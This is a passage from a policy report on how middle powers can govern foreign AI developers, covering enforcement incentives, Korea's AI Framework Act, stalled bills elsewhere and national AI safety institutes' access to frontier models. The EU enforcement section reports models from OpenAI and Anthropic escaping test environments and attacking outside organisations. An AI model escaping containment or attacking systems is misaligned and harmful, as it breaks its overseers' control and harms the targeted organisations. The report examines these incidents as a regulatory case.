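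A larger partner would help more than a ninth small one. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), produced by the Brussels research centre CERRE with support from Amazon and Microsoft, recommends that the EU work with middle powers on a common approach to AI governance.

A developer with no assets in a small country can refuse to pay a fine and leave, so even a very large fine threatens it with little more than the loss of its profit there, which is $60 million in this example. Copying the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would not change this, even though the fine would be $1.5 billion for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. Threatening to block the service has the same limit. The developer would spend $40 million to avoid a block only if it thought one was more than two-thirds likely.

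The model leaves out retaliation by the developer's home government. Retaliation would fall on the borrower, but it would also affect the developer's decision by lowering p, since a regulator that fears tariffs is less likely to act. The model also omits precedent. A developer might refuse even a $2 million rule if it expected twenty other countries to follow with their own versions, or it might leave one small market to warn larger ones. Other omitted factors make compliance more likely. A developer that leaves loses customers to a rival, and Crum argues that AI companies may value regulation because it helps the public trust their products.

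The model also doesn't measure how much safer a rule makes anyone. The developer obeys the copied rule because it has already done most of what the rule requires. The country may still gain direct access to documents, a named contact at the company and a duty that remains in force if the original rule is repealed. To get a developer to do something new, the country needs a stronger threat or more partners.

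### Three governments that restricted access

**South Korea and DeepSeek.** In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended. Existing users could keep using it, and the Chinese company's website stayed open. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included what users typed into the chatbot, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped that transfer, revised its privacy policy for Korea and let users opt out of having their conversations used in training. Downloads resumed in late April.

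These changes did not alter the model already in use, although the new choice about training could affect the data for later models. The suspension could not have kept the model out of Korea, because DeepSeek had published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and Korean firms could run it on their own computers.

Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same the next day. Users had been getting Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. xAI had just limited image generation on X, its social network, to paying subscribers. A few days after the blocks, xAI said that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and that it would prevent users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and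 Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February.

The company's response can't be credited to the two governments alone, because authorities in Britain, the EU and California were pressing it at the same time. The company announced restrictions on the service, some of them based on the user's location, but did not announce retraining the underlying model. That fits Christoph's view of what a company can vary by market.

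These cases suggest that a country without frontier developers can sometimes get a foreign company to change its service within weeks. All three governments already had agencies with powers over privacy or online content, and the harm was visible from inside the country. Neither condition holds for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and by the time that harm became visible, it would be too late to prevent it by blocking the service.

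Copying the AI Act would not have given Indonesia or Malaysia a better tool. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* notes that the Act did not directly cover sexual images of children or intimate images made without consent, partly because its drafters left such crimes to other European laws. A country that copies only the Act doesn't get those laws.

### American pressure

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that attempts to govern US developers from outside no longer work. He accepts much of the technical case for the EU's approach. He thinks developing wholly separate AI products for Europe is infeasible, and he calls the safety chapter of the Code a very effective tool. He objects on political grounds, because he expects that when a requirement becomes burdensome, the developer will get help from the US administration and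 use its own economic weight to avoid it, which in the model's terms means that p falls as c rises.

Leicht also thinks such rules were most likely to succeed when they drew little attention. The GDPR took hold while mid-level officials could still settle technology policy among themselves, and companies had built their systems around it before opposition became strong. AI now has the attention of heads of government, and he doubts that even a Democratic administration would invite Europe to continue regulating American AI companies. He is also unsure that the EU's transparency rules add enough to SB 53 to justify the effort, and would rather these countries prepare for misuse at home.

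The United States has shown that it will use trade pressure against foreign technology rules. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies. That June, Canada withdrew a tax on large digital firms two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change how it treated American companies.

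Canada's tax is a weaker precedent for AI safety than it looks. The tax fell mainly on American firms, while a copy of SB 53 would require documents that California already requires, so it is harder to call discriminatory. The Trump administration could still object, since it has opposed state AI laws too. CEPA notes that the administration kept pressing for light regulation after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against halting enforcement of those laws for ten years. But a rule that costs a developer $2 million gives it little reason to ask Washington for help. Leicht's argument applies better to demands for something new, which in the model a small country could rarely enforce anyway.

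### What the EU has done with its powers

The European Union can impose new requirements, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce them. When the Code was published, Soder and Prović (2025) wrote in *From Code to Compliance* that its success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it. Events that summer provided a first test.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology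 commissioner, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg's account that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation, a fine or an order to change anything.

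This is some evidence against Leicht. The Office refused to settle for what two leading American developers had volunteered, and both answered its formal requests. A British institute that depends on goodwill could not have insisted. But answering questions demands little of a developer, and Leicht's prediction is about enforcement that hurts. The real test would be an order to change how a developer contains its models during testing, or a large fine, followed by an objection from Washington. Even if the EU passed that test, a country with a fiftieth of its population could not assume it would do as well.

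The investigations may fail on legal grounds before politics becomes a factor. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether it covers models that escape during testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking believe the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers questioned that reading in October. If they are right, the Act's reach is weakest while a developer is still testing its model, and a country that copied the exemption would have the same gap.

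## What have these countries enacted, and what became of laws modelled on the EU's?

Few countries have that gap, because few have copied the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Governments that borrowed from the Act mostly took its rules for high-risk uses, and several of their bills have not become law. South Korea has gone furthest. Its law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on the most advanced models, but the government suspended fines for at least the first year.

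### Counting provisions rather than laws

Because a list of AI laws can make a country look more active than it is, Schwab and colleagues recorded what the individual sections of each law, guideline, strategy or bill require, of whom, and with what legal force. Five researchers searched official texts from the study's twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept 101 instruments that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that dealt with risks specific to it.

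From these they extracted 382 provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded 205 absences, where a completed search found nothing, so readers can distinguish countries with no rule from countries nobody checked. The total means little by itself because twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only eighty combinations, so most of the absences must concern single instruments.

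Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, were binding and in force. The EU and Brazil had more than half of these, with 26 and 18, while Britain had 12 and South Korea 8. Many more provisions, 181, were recommendations, and 126 of those came from bodies with no enforcement powers.

Ten jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own. Seven were Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa. France and Germany are included only because their binding rules come from the EU. The tenth appears to be the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai. South Africa had no provisions in any of the four areas, binding or not, after its government withdrew a draft national policy in April.

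Binding rules on AI do not always apply to the developers of models. All twelve British provisions are in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and neither places any duty on providers of general-purpose models. Brazil's eighteen come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules. One covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material, but not the developer whose model produced it. Peru, which CEPA treated as the main country to have copied the EU Act, has a binding criminal statute in the survey but nothing on assessing or evaluating models or reporting incidents.

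Schwab and colleagues also found that countries other than South Korea adopted the EU Act's category of high-risk systems, but none of them adopted its category of general-purpose models by name.

These counts have several limits. Each section of an instrument usually produced one record, however much it demanded, so a high count indicates a lot of text, not necessarily strict rules. The researchers based their categories partly on the EU Act, which raises the EU's score. They left out defence and national security, where states may have unpublished rules, as well as court rulings and most voluntary company commitments. They used Anthropic's model Claude Opus to help extract about 80 percent of the records, then checked each one against the original text. They also relied on machine translation for Korean, which matters because Korea is the study's most distinctive case. Outside experts reviewed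 the results for every country.

The twenty in the survey are not a random sample either. The survey omits Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which both passed general AI laws with risk categories in late 2025, so it cannot show that laws of this type usually fail to pass.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found a similar pattern by a different method. They scored 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI risks, using public information up to 31 August. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study comes from the World Internet Conference, a body based in Beijing. One weakness, which the other survey shares, is that it could not cover what officials do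 with their powers in private.

### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Framework Act in December 2024. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with its Enforcement Decree, which contains the numbers and much of the detail. Korea is the only country in Schwab and colleagues' sample that imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models through its own law rather than EU law.

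The Act sets duties for three kinds of AI. Companies offering generative AI must tell users that AI produced the content. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health, energy and transport, must plan for risks and maintain human oversight. This category resembles the EU's high-risk systems. The third kind is the most advanced models. The Newsis article *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026) lists three conditions for them: training used at least 10^26 operations, the system uses the most advanced technology, and it threatens critical harm to fundamental rights. If a system meets all three, its risks must be identified, assessed, reduced and continuously monitored.

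A model that crosses the EU's lower threshold is covered unless its provider can show that it is an exception. In Korea, a model must cross the threshold to be covered, but that alone isn't enough. The last two rows of the table below apply both sets of rules to hypothetical models.

| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^25 operations | At least 10^26 operations |
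| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes systemic risk | The model meets one of three conditions |
| Model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | In the class unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Outside the class |
| Model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, since overtaken by newer ones | In the class unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Probably outside the class |

Even in Korea, the provider of the smaller model may have to label its output, and a hospital system built on the model could count as high-impact.

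Korean users may be no less safe as a result, at least while the developer sells the same model in Europe. The gap matters more for models that developers keep out of the EU or release in Korea first. It also grows as training becomes more efficient and more of the capable models fall below 10^26.

The two systems also differ in the dangers they name. Schwab and colleagues found none of the EU's catastrophic risk categories, such as loss of control, in the Korean Act, which refers to broader concerns such as fundamental rights, public health and critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't require developers to test for mass-casualty weapon risks, though a Korean official could reasonably decide that such a weapon threatens the right to life.

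### Reaching companies outside Korea

The Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. To make that practical, it requires some foreign companies to appoint a domestic agent, a person or firm in Korea that deals with the government for them. *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, a lawyer's newspaper column (이, 2026), traces this requirement to Korean laws on telecommunications, online networks and personal data, which had used such agents for years, rather than to the EU's similar authorised representative. Officials therefore had experience with domestic agents when they applied the requirement to AI.

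The duty applies to a company with no address or office in Korea that meets any one of four tests:

- annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million)
- annual revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine for disobeying an order under the Act.

The agent submits the results of the safety measures for the most advanced models, asks the ministry whether a system is high-impact, and helps with the duties for high-impact systems. If the agent breaks the law while doing this, the company is responsible.

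By 7 August only Anthropic had registered a domestic representative, according to the ZDNet Korea report *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026). Other foreign companies were already talking to the science ministry through working-level channels, and the ministry planned to press them to register formally.

The fine for having no agent is 20 million won (about $14,000), whether it is the first offence or the third. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, while the EU can fine a provider at least several hundred times as much. A company that breaks the safety duties for advanced models can be fined only if the ministry issues an order and the company ignores it.

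The government suspended investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026. In the terms of the earlier model, the sanction F was tiny and the chance p of having to pay it was close to zero, so fear of a fine does not explain why Anthropic registered. Appointing an agent costs little, and a company may want good relations with a ministry that also shapes industrial policy. The other companies could talk to the ministry without appointing one, and they faced no consequences for eight months.

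### A first year spent on labels

There is no public sign that any model has met all three conditions for the advanced class, and the suspension of investigations makes it harder to find out. Outsiders can only estimate training compute, and the ministry needs information from the developer to get a more accurate figure. The other two conditions depend on officials' judgement, which they have not yet had to defend in an enforcement case.

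Korean companies have mostly worried about more ordinary matters. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports 461 online enquiries to the ministry's support desk by late September. Of these, 212 concerned transparency duties such as labelling AI content, and 117 were about what counts as high-impact AI. One dispute was over watermarks that only a machine can read. The ministry's guidelines allow them but require companies that use them to tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Companies complained that this removes most of the reason for hiding the mark.

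Few start-ups were prepared at first. In a survey presented to parliament in January, 2 percent of 101 said they had a compliance plan and were preparing. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reports that figure. It also reports that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government on 8 December to extend the suspension beyond January 2027 because the detailed rules for high-impact AI were still not final. The complaint is fair for high-impact systems, but it is a weaker reason to delay the duties for advanced models, which would fall on a handful of large companies that already publish safety frameworks elsewhere.

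Members of parliament have tried to change the law in several directions. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One, from the conservative lawmaker Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Kim's office argued that the current law has no adequate system for dangerous models. Another bill would exempt minor editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty.

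The government wants to catch up with the leading AI countries. In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that slowing down meant something quite different for a country that was still behind (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*). For 2027, the ministry planned to allocate more than 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won to safety and trust (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*).

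Industry opposition and the government's own ambitions explain the slow enforcement fairly well. Foreign pressure may also contribute, since South Korea promised the United States in November 2025 that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies, and the duty to appoint an agent applies only to foreign ones. But the suspension also protects Korean start-ups, which asked for it. No one will know whether the law can make a foreign developer do anything burdensome until the ministry tries to enforce it.

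### Chile: a close copy with few friends

Chile's government sent its AI bill to Congress in May 2024, the same month EU ministers gave the AI Act their final approval. Like the Act, the bill sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and puts duties on providers and deployers. Schwab and colleagues found four mandatory provisions on evaluation in the bill. One of the two Chilean experts they consulted described the government's later substitute text as closely modelled on the EU Act.

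That expert said academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the bill at public hearings. Both experts noted that the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it, and they expected it to go no further in its present form. The bill was still before the legislature at the end of July.

Domestic politics is the best explanation for the failure of Chile's bill. The bill lost its sponsor in an election and had too few other defenders to survive the change. Industry opposition alone does not explain the objections at the hearings, because groups that often want stricter rules objected too. Accounts from two experts are limited evidence, and neither shows what each group disliked. Still, a bill that closely follows a foreign law can leave every local group feeling that it had no part in the drafting. Chile may also lack the technical staff to enforce such a law,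 but the bill did not get far enough to test that.

### Brazil: strong institutions and a slow Congress

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338, in May 2023, before the EU had finished its own law. A commission of jurists had prepared a draft. The bill combines European-style risk categories, including a list of banned uses, with rights for people affected by AI systems. It would also require providers to report serious incidents, but Article 42 leaves the deadline for authorities to set later.

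The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. Before the vote, senators took social media recommendation systems off the high-risk list, after resistance from technology companies and opposition parties. Industry groups warned about compliance costs. Artists and developers fought over whether companies should pay for copyrighted work used in training, a question the EU Act had largely left to copyright law. At the end of July 2026, more than three years after its introduction, the bill was still in committee.

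While Congress debated, the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts' administration, adopted binding rules for the courts' own use of AI, and the electoral court adopted binding rules for AI in campaigns. Each could act within powers it already had, so missing institutions are a poor explanation for the delay in Congress. A general law has to settle disputes between platforms, artists, banks and several regulators at once, and any of them can slow it down.

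In July 2025 the United States opened a trade investigation that covered Brazil's digital rules, among other matters. The investigation may have made lawmakers more cautious, but senators had weakened the bill on social media seven months earlier, so domestic lobbying had an effect before American pressure could have.

### Canada: a bill that both sides disliked

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was loosely modelled on the EU Act. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, when the EU Act was still a proposal. AIDA adopted the EU's idea of stricter duties for riskier systems, which it called "high-impact", but left the definition of that term to later regulations. It allowed fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, for the most serious offences.

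Civil society groups and academics objected that the government had consulted too few people before drafting the bill, and that the ministry responsible for promoting the industry would have enforced it. Companies complained that they could not tell which systems it covered. ChatGPT was released five months after the bill was introduced. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments that included duties for general-purpose systems, so the parliamentary committee had to study a text that the government was still rewriting.

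AIDA died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced plans to resign and had the parliamentary session ended. Foreign pressure cannot explain that, because Trump returned to office only two weeks later. Trudeau's decision had nothing to do with AI, but it came two and a half years after the bill was introduced. The bill could probably have passed by then if the government had badly wanted it or a broad coalition had supported it.

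The next government chose not to revive AIDA in full. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed expected Canada not to adopt a general AI law because it prioritises commercialising the technology. Canada has a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, but the same expert thought it carried little weight because the major frontier developers had not signed it. Trump's pressure over Canada's digital tax may have made a new law less attractive, though no evidence so far shows that it was decisive.

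### Kenya and Nigeria: too early to call

Kenya's AI bill dates from February 2026 and Nigeria's broader digital economy bill from November 2025. Both were in committee when the survey closed, five and eight months later, which was too soon to call them stalled.

The Kenyan and Nigerian bills would both require providers to assess risks. Kenya's would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner with power to enforce the law. Nigeria's contains no prohibitions on AI uses and no duty to report incidents. Both would have a regulator accredit the auditors who check AI systems, an arrangement that Schwab and colleagues trace to financial and standards regulation. This important part of both bills is therefore not copied from the EU Act. The Act lets providers assess themselves in many cases, so the two bills may turn out to be stricter on this point.

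Missing institutions are a greater worry in Kenya than in Brazil or Canada, but the trouble would come after parliament passed a law. Although parliament can create a commissioner quickly, finding people who can judge a frontier developer's risk assessment takes years, and those people can earn far more at the developer. Kenya could reduce the danger by giving the new office a few simple tasks first. Starting with checks on every foreign provider's model would be what Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing.

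These bills, together with the Brazilian and Chilean ones, would place some of the sample's most demanding duties on providers. Three of the four countries are in the lower half of the survey's ranking by economic weight, technical resources and diplomatic influence, while several countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. One possible reason is that a legislature risks less politically by imposing strict duties when few of its voters work for the companies that must obey them. South Korea doesn't fit this pattern, and four bills are too few to establish it.

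### Japan: advice that companies follow

Japan knew the European model well but did not adopt it. In May 2025 its parliament passed an AI law aimed mainly at promoting research and use. The law asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties for refusing. The government had said it wanted Japan to be the most AI-friendly country in the world, and it preferred to apply existing laws to specific harms and leave the rest to guidance.

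Schwab and colleagues found 25 provisions on general-purpose AI in Japan, in four pieces of soft law and one strategy. None was legally binding, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert's example was the screening of telecommunications suppliers on security grounds, where the government's guidance named no supplier but everyone understood which one it meant. A 2026 guideline on buying generative AI works in a similar way. Companies that want to sell to the government must pass checks before release and again after a major change to the model.

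This is one expert's account, and foreign companies may follow a ministry's guidance less readily than domestic ones. Japanese firms expect to deal with the same officials for decades over licences, contracts and subsidies. A Californian developer has less reason to comply, unless it wants government customers. So Japan's soft law also relies on an institution, the long relationship between ministries and companies. A country that copied the guidance without that relationship would probably gain little beyond the document itself.

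None of the four explanations for a stalled bill applies to Japan, because its government wasn't trying to pass one. It had the administrative capacity for binding rules but judged that their drawbacks would outweigh their benefits. The ministries, as well as industry, preferred not to have them.

### The EU was late as well

The EU has struggled to implement its own AI law on schedule, which makes it less convincing that Chile and the others borrowed a law too sophisticated for them. The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed waiting until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. European standards bodies had missed their deadlines, and many member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

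A company that follows one of the standards can presume that it complies with the law. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example. A country that copied the chapter in 2024 would have had the same vague phrases, no standards to explain them, and fewer experts to write standards of its own.

Industry lobbying and American pressure also contributed to the European delay. People usually offer these explanations when a borrowed law fails, but here they apply to the EU, where the law originated. When a bill stalls in Brasília for similar reasons, borrowing may have little to do with it.

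The EU kept closer to its timetable for general-purpose models. The Code of Practice appeared two months late, in July 2025, but this delayed neither the duties nor their enforcement. However, Schwab and colleagues note that no harmonised standard yet exists for these models, and that the EU has removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid. The code's safety commitments, the most detailed in this survey, therefore bind only the companies that sign it.

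Most countries that borrowed from the EU's AI Act took its rules for high-risk systems, which the EU then postponed by at least sixteen months. They could not have known in 2023 or 2024 that this would happen. A government drafting a law now can check which of the Act's duties are in force, and which of those have supporting standards, before it copies any of them.

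## What does a copied AI safety institute need before it can test frontier models?

A government that cannot get an AI law through parliament can still open a testing institute, because a body without legal powers needs little or no legislation. Canada launched its institute in November 2024, two months before its AI bill died. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia have also followed Britain in opening institutes. A ministry can copy the name, mission statement and organisation chart within months, but hiring people who can test a frontier model takes longer, and only the developer can supply a model before its release.

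### What Britain had at the start

The £100 million that Britain gave the forerunner of the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 came on top of £900 million for computing, according to the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The institute has since put its budget at £66 million a year, and it has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board. Some of its policy staff came from the prime minister's office and the national security agencies. These people could do more than run tests, because a developer's researchers are more likely to discuss an unreleased model with former colleagues, and a government specialist may know whether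 an answer about a pathogen would help someone build a weapon.

Britain also had developers willing to cooperate. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* reports that the sixteen included one from OpenAI. The tests took place "ahead of statutory powers", according to the headline, and the institute still doesn't have those powers.

Being first probably helped too. In 2023, a developer that wanted to look responsible had to satisfy only one government asking to test its models. A new institute needs time from engineers who already handle requests from several other institutes.

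### Six imitators

The table compares the British institute with six later ones. Where an entry is "unclear", the institute may still have a budget, or an agreement that neither side has announced.

| Institute | Budget and staff | Agreements with developers | Main work | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff | Voluntary early access from leading developers | Testing frontier models | Many, including Claude Mythos Preview |
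| Canada | C$50m pledged in 2024 | Unclear | Research and building capacity to test | Joint exercises |
| Japan | Unclear | OpenAI, Anthropic | Testing guides and coordination between ministries | Joint exercises |
| South Korea | Six technical evaluators | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Testing models | A list of 42 models; a report on agents with Singapore |
| Singapore | $37m set-up funding in 2022 | Unclear | Research and testing methods | Joint exercises; the report with South Korea |
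| India | Unclear | Unclear | Coordinating research by universities and other partners | Unclear |
| Australia | A$29.9m at launch | Anthropic | Assessing models and advising regulators | Joint exercises, before the institute opened |

The Canadian and Singaporean sums come from Araujo and colleagues and date from 2024 or earlier. Canada has since renamed its institute and promised to expand it. Schwab and colleagues report that the country's national research council recently advertised for people to evaluate frontier models, which suggests that Canada has yet to build much of this capacity.

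South Korea shows that an institute's agreements can far exceed its staff's capacity. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) counts 200 people evaluating AI safety in Britain, 34 in the United States and six in South Korea. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, links the Korean figure to Lee Jeong-heon, a governing-party lawmaker on parliament's science committee. Such counts depend on who qualifies as an evaluator. The Korean institute itself (인공지능안전연구소, 2026) reports that about 30 of its researchers attended a January workshop with American officials on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But even 30 would be a small team. The science ministry's entire planned 2027 budget for AI safety and trust, which 박 put at under 30 billion won, is about a quarter of what the British institute receives in a year.

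The Korean institute nonetheless tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026, between two and three a month. The British institute tested 16 in its first year with far more people. The Korean tests were probably much narrower, but outsiders can't check, because the institute published only the models' names and the subjects tested. ZDNet Korea reports that people in the industry suspect detailed scores would have embarrassed Korean developers by showing how far they trailed foreign ones.

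Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, is connected to thirteen government bodies and five research organisations, according to 内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office paper. It has concentrated on publishing guides rather than testing frontier models. The guides cover evaluating AI and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They suit a country where companies tend to follow official guidance, but the government can't learn from them what a new model can do. The economy ministry wants the institute to do more. 経済産業省's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) says that weak staffing and funding have left the institute unable to do its job properly, and compares it with British and American institutes that can evaluate models themselves.

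Other governments should be cautious about treating staff as the main obstacle. The United States has 34 evaluators and agreements with five frontier developers. Those developers are American companies, and the US government can restrict what they export.

### Three ways to examine a model

An institute's findings depend heavily on how it gets access to the model. If a developer shares a model before release, it can still respond to the institute's findings by changing the model, its safeguards or the launch date. The developer may also supply a version without the usual refusals, so that testers can measure capabilities the refusals would hide. It may let testers read the model's reasoning, or tell them which safeguards it plans to add. But testers usually have little time, and the developer may change the model after they finish.

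Any institute can pay to test a released model through the public interface that customers use. This can show whether the finished product refuses dangerous requests in Malay, leaks personal data or takes actions that the user did not approve. It is a poor way to measure dangerous knowledge, because a refusal hides what the model could have answered. The developer can also see the test questions, suspend an account for repeated questions about nerve agents, or update the model between two rounds of testing. If a developer offers a model only to selected customers, an institute outside that group cannot test it this way.

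An institute can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. It can then repeat a test exactly, keep its questions secret, remove the safeguards by further training and study how the model works inside. This takes engineers and a good deal of computing power. The model has already been released by then and nobody can recall the copies, but the institute can still warn a hospital or bank that plans to build on it. The findings are weak evidence about a more capable closed model from another company.

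A small institute can do useful work by the second and third routes without permission, but it needs the first to find a danger before the public has the model.

### Who could test Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that by early June the US government had access, as did twelve Anthropic partners (mostly American technology companies and banks) and more than 40 other organisations that the company did not name.

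Britain's institute received the model and in April published an evaluation of its performance in simulated cyberattacks. The EU said that Anthropic had offered it access after talks, and Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for risks to the financial system. Chatham House describes the rest of the world as excluded. Having an institute was therefore not enough to get access, since Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all had one.

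A signed agreement did not guarantee access either, because an agreement with a company could not override an order from that company's own government. After the US export order of 12 June cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most advanced models, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) described calls in South Korea to develop a domestic model and use the country's position in chip manufacturing as leverage. Six days after the order, the Korean science ministry signed a safety agreement with Anthropic. According to ZDNet Korea, they agreed to assess models in Korean, red-team AI agents and share information about cyber threats.

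South Korea had also signed with OpenAI the day before. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) describes an agreement to exchange technical information and work on a common testing framework. These commitments are much easier for a developer to keep than a promise to deliver every new model a month before launch.

The British institute can lose access too. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. This was the first time the company had bypassed it, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior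 official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners.

The White House reversed its position in October. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again share models with Britain before release without coming into conflict with the administration. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He was very confident that the institute could test the latest models, but Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, also quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

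The American executive order of June asks developers to give US agencies 30 days with a model before release. Even without a ban on foreign access, this could keep a foreign institute from testing the model before launch. If a developer schedules the launch for 30 days after finishing the model, and the foreign institute has to wait until the US agencies are done, the institute gets the model on launch day.

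A British law requiring tests before release might not have helped in September either. Such a law would normally apply to models offered in Britain, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Britain would still have had an interest in the test results, since a model used in the United States could find flaws in software that British hospitals run.

Britain's institute is limited mainly by access to models. It had money, computing power and the largest staff of any such institute in Edaily's comparison, but it still depended on a decision in Washington. South Korea's institute has too few staff. If OpenAI gave it a new model for a month, its six evaluators could examine perhaps one or two dangers in any depth. An institute needs access and staff at the same time, because it can't save early access for use after it has hired people.

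Some governments now ask for information about what the models discover, as well as for the models. In June, Japan released a draft revision of its AI plan with Mythos in mind. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the draft calls for closer work with foreign agencies and developers. iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* describes a later effort to get American AI firms to share information about software flaws. A list of flaws would let Japanese companies repair their software even if Japanese testers had no access to the model, but it would not show whether the model might deceive its users or resist being shut down.

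### Six binding provisions out of 136

An institute that finds something dangerous usually cannot order anyone to fix it. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI in sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions, but only six are in binding law. Two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's.

The Korean provision, Article 30 of the AI Framework Act, is weaker than it sounds because it mainly supports voluntary verification and certification. That may explain why the same paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

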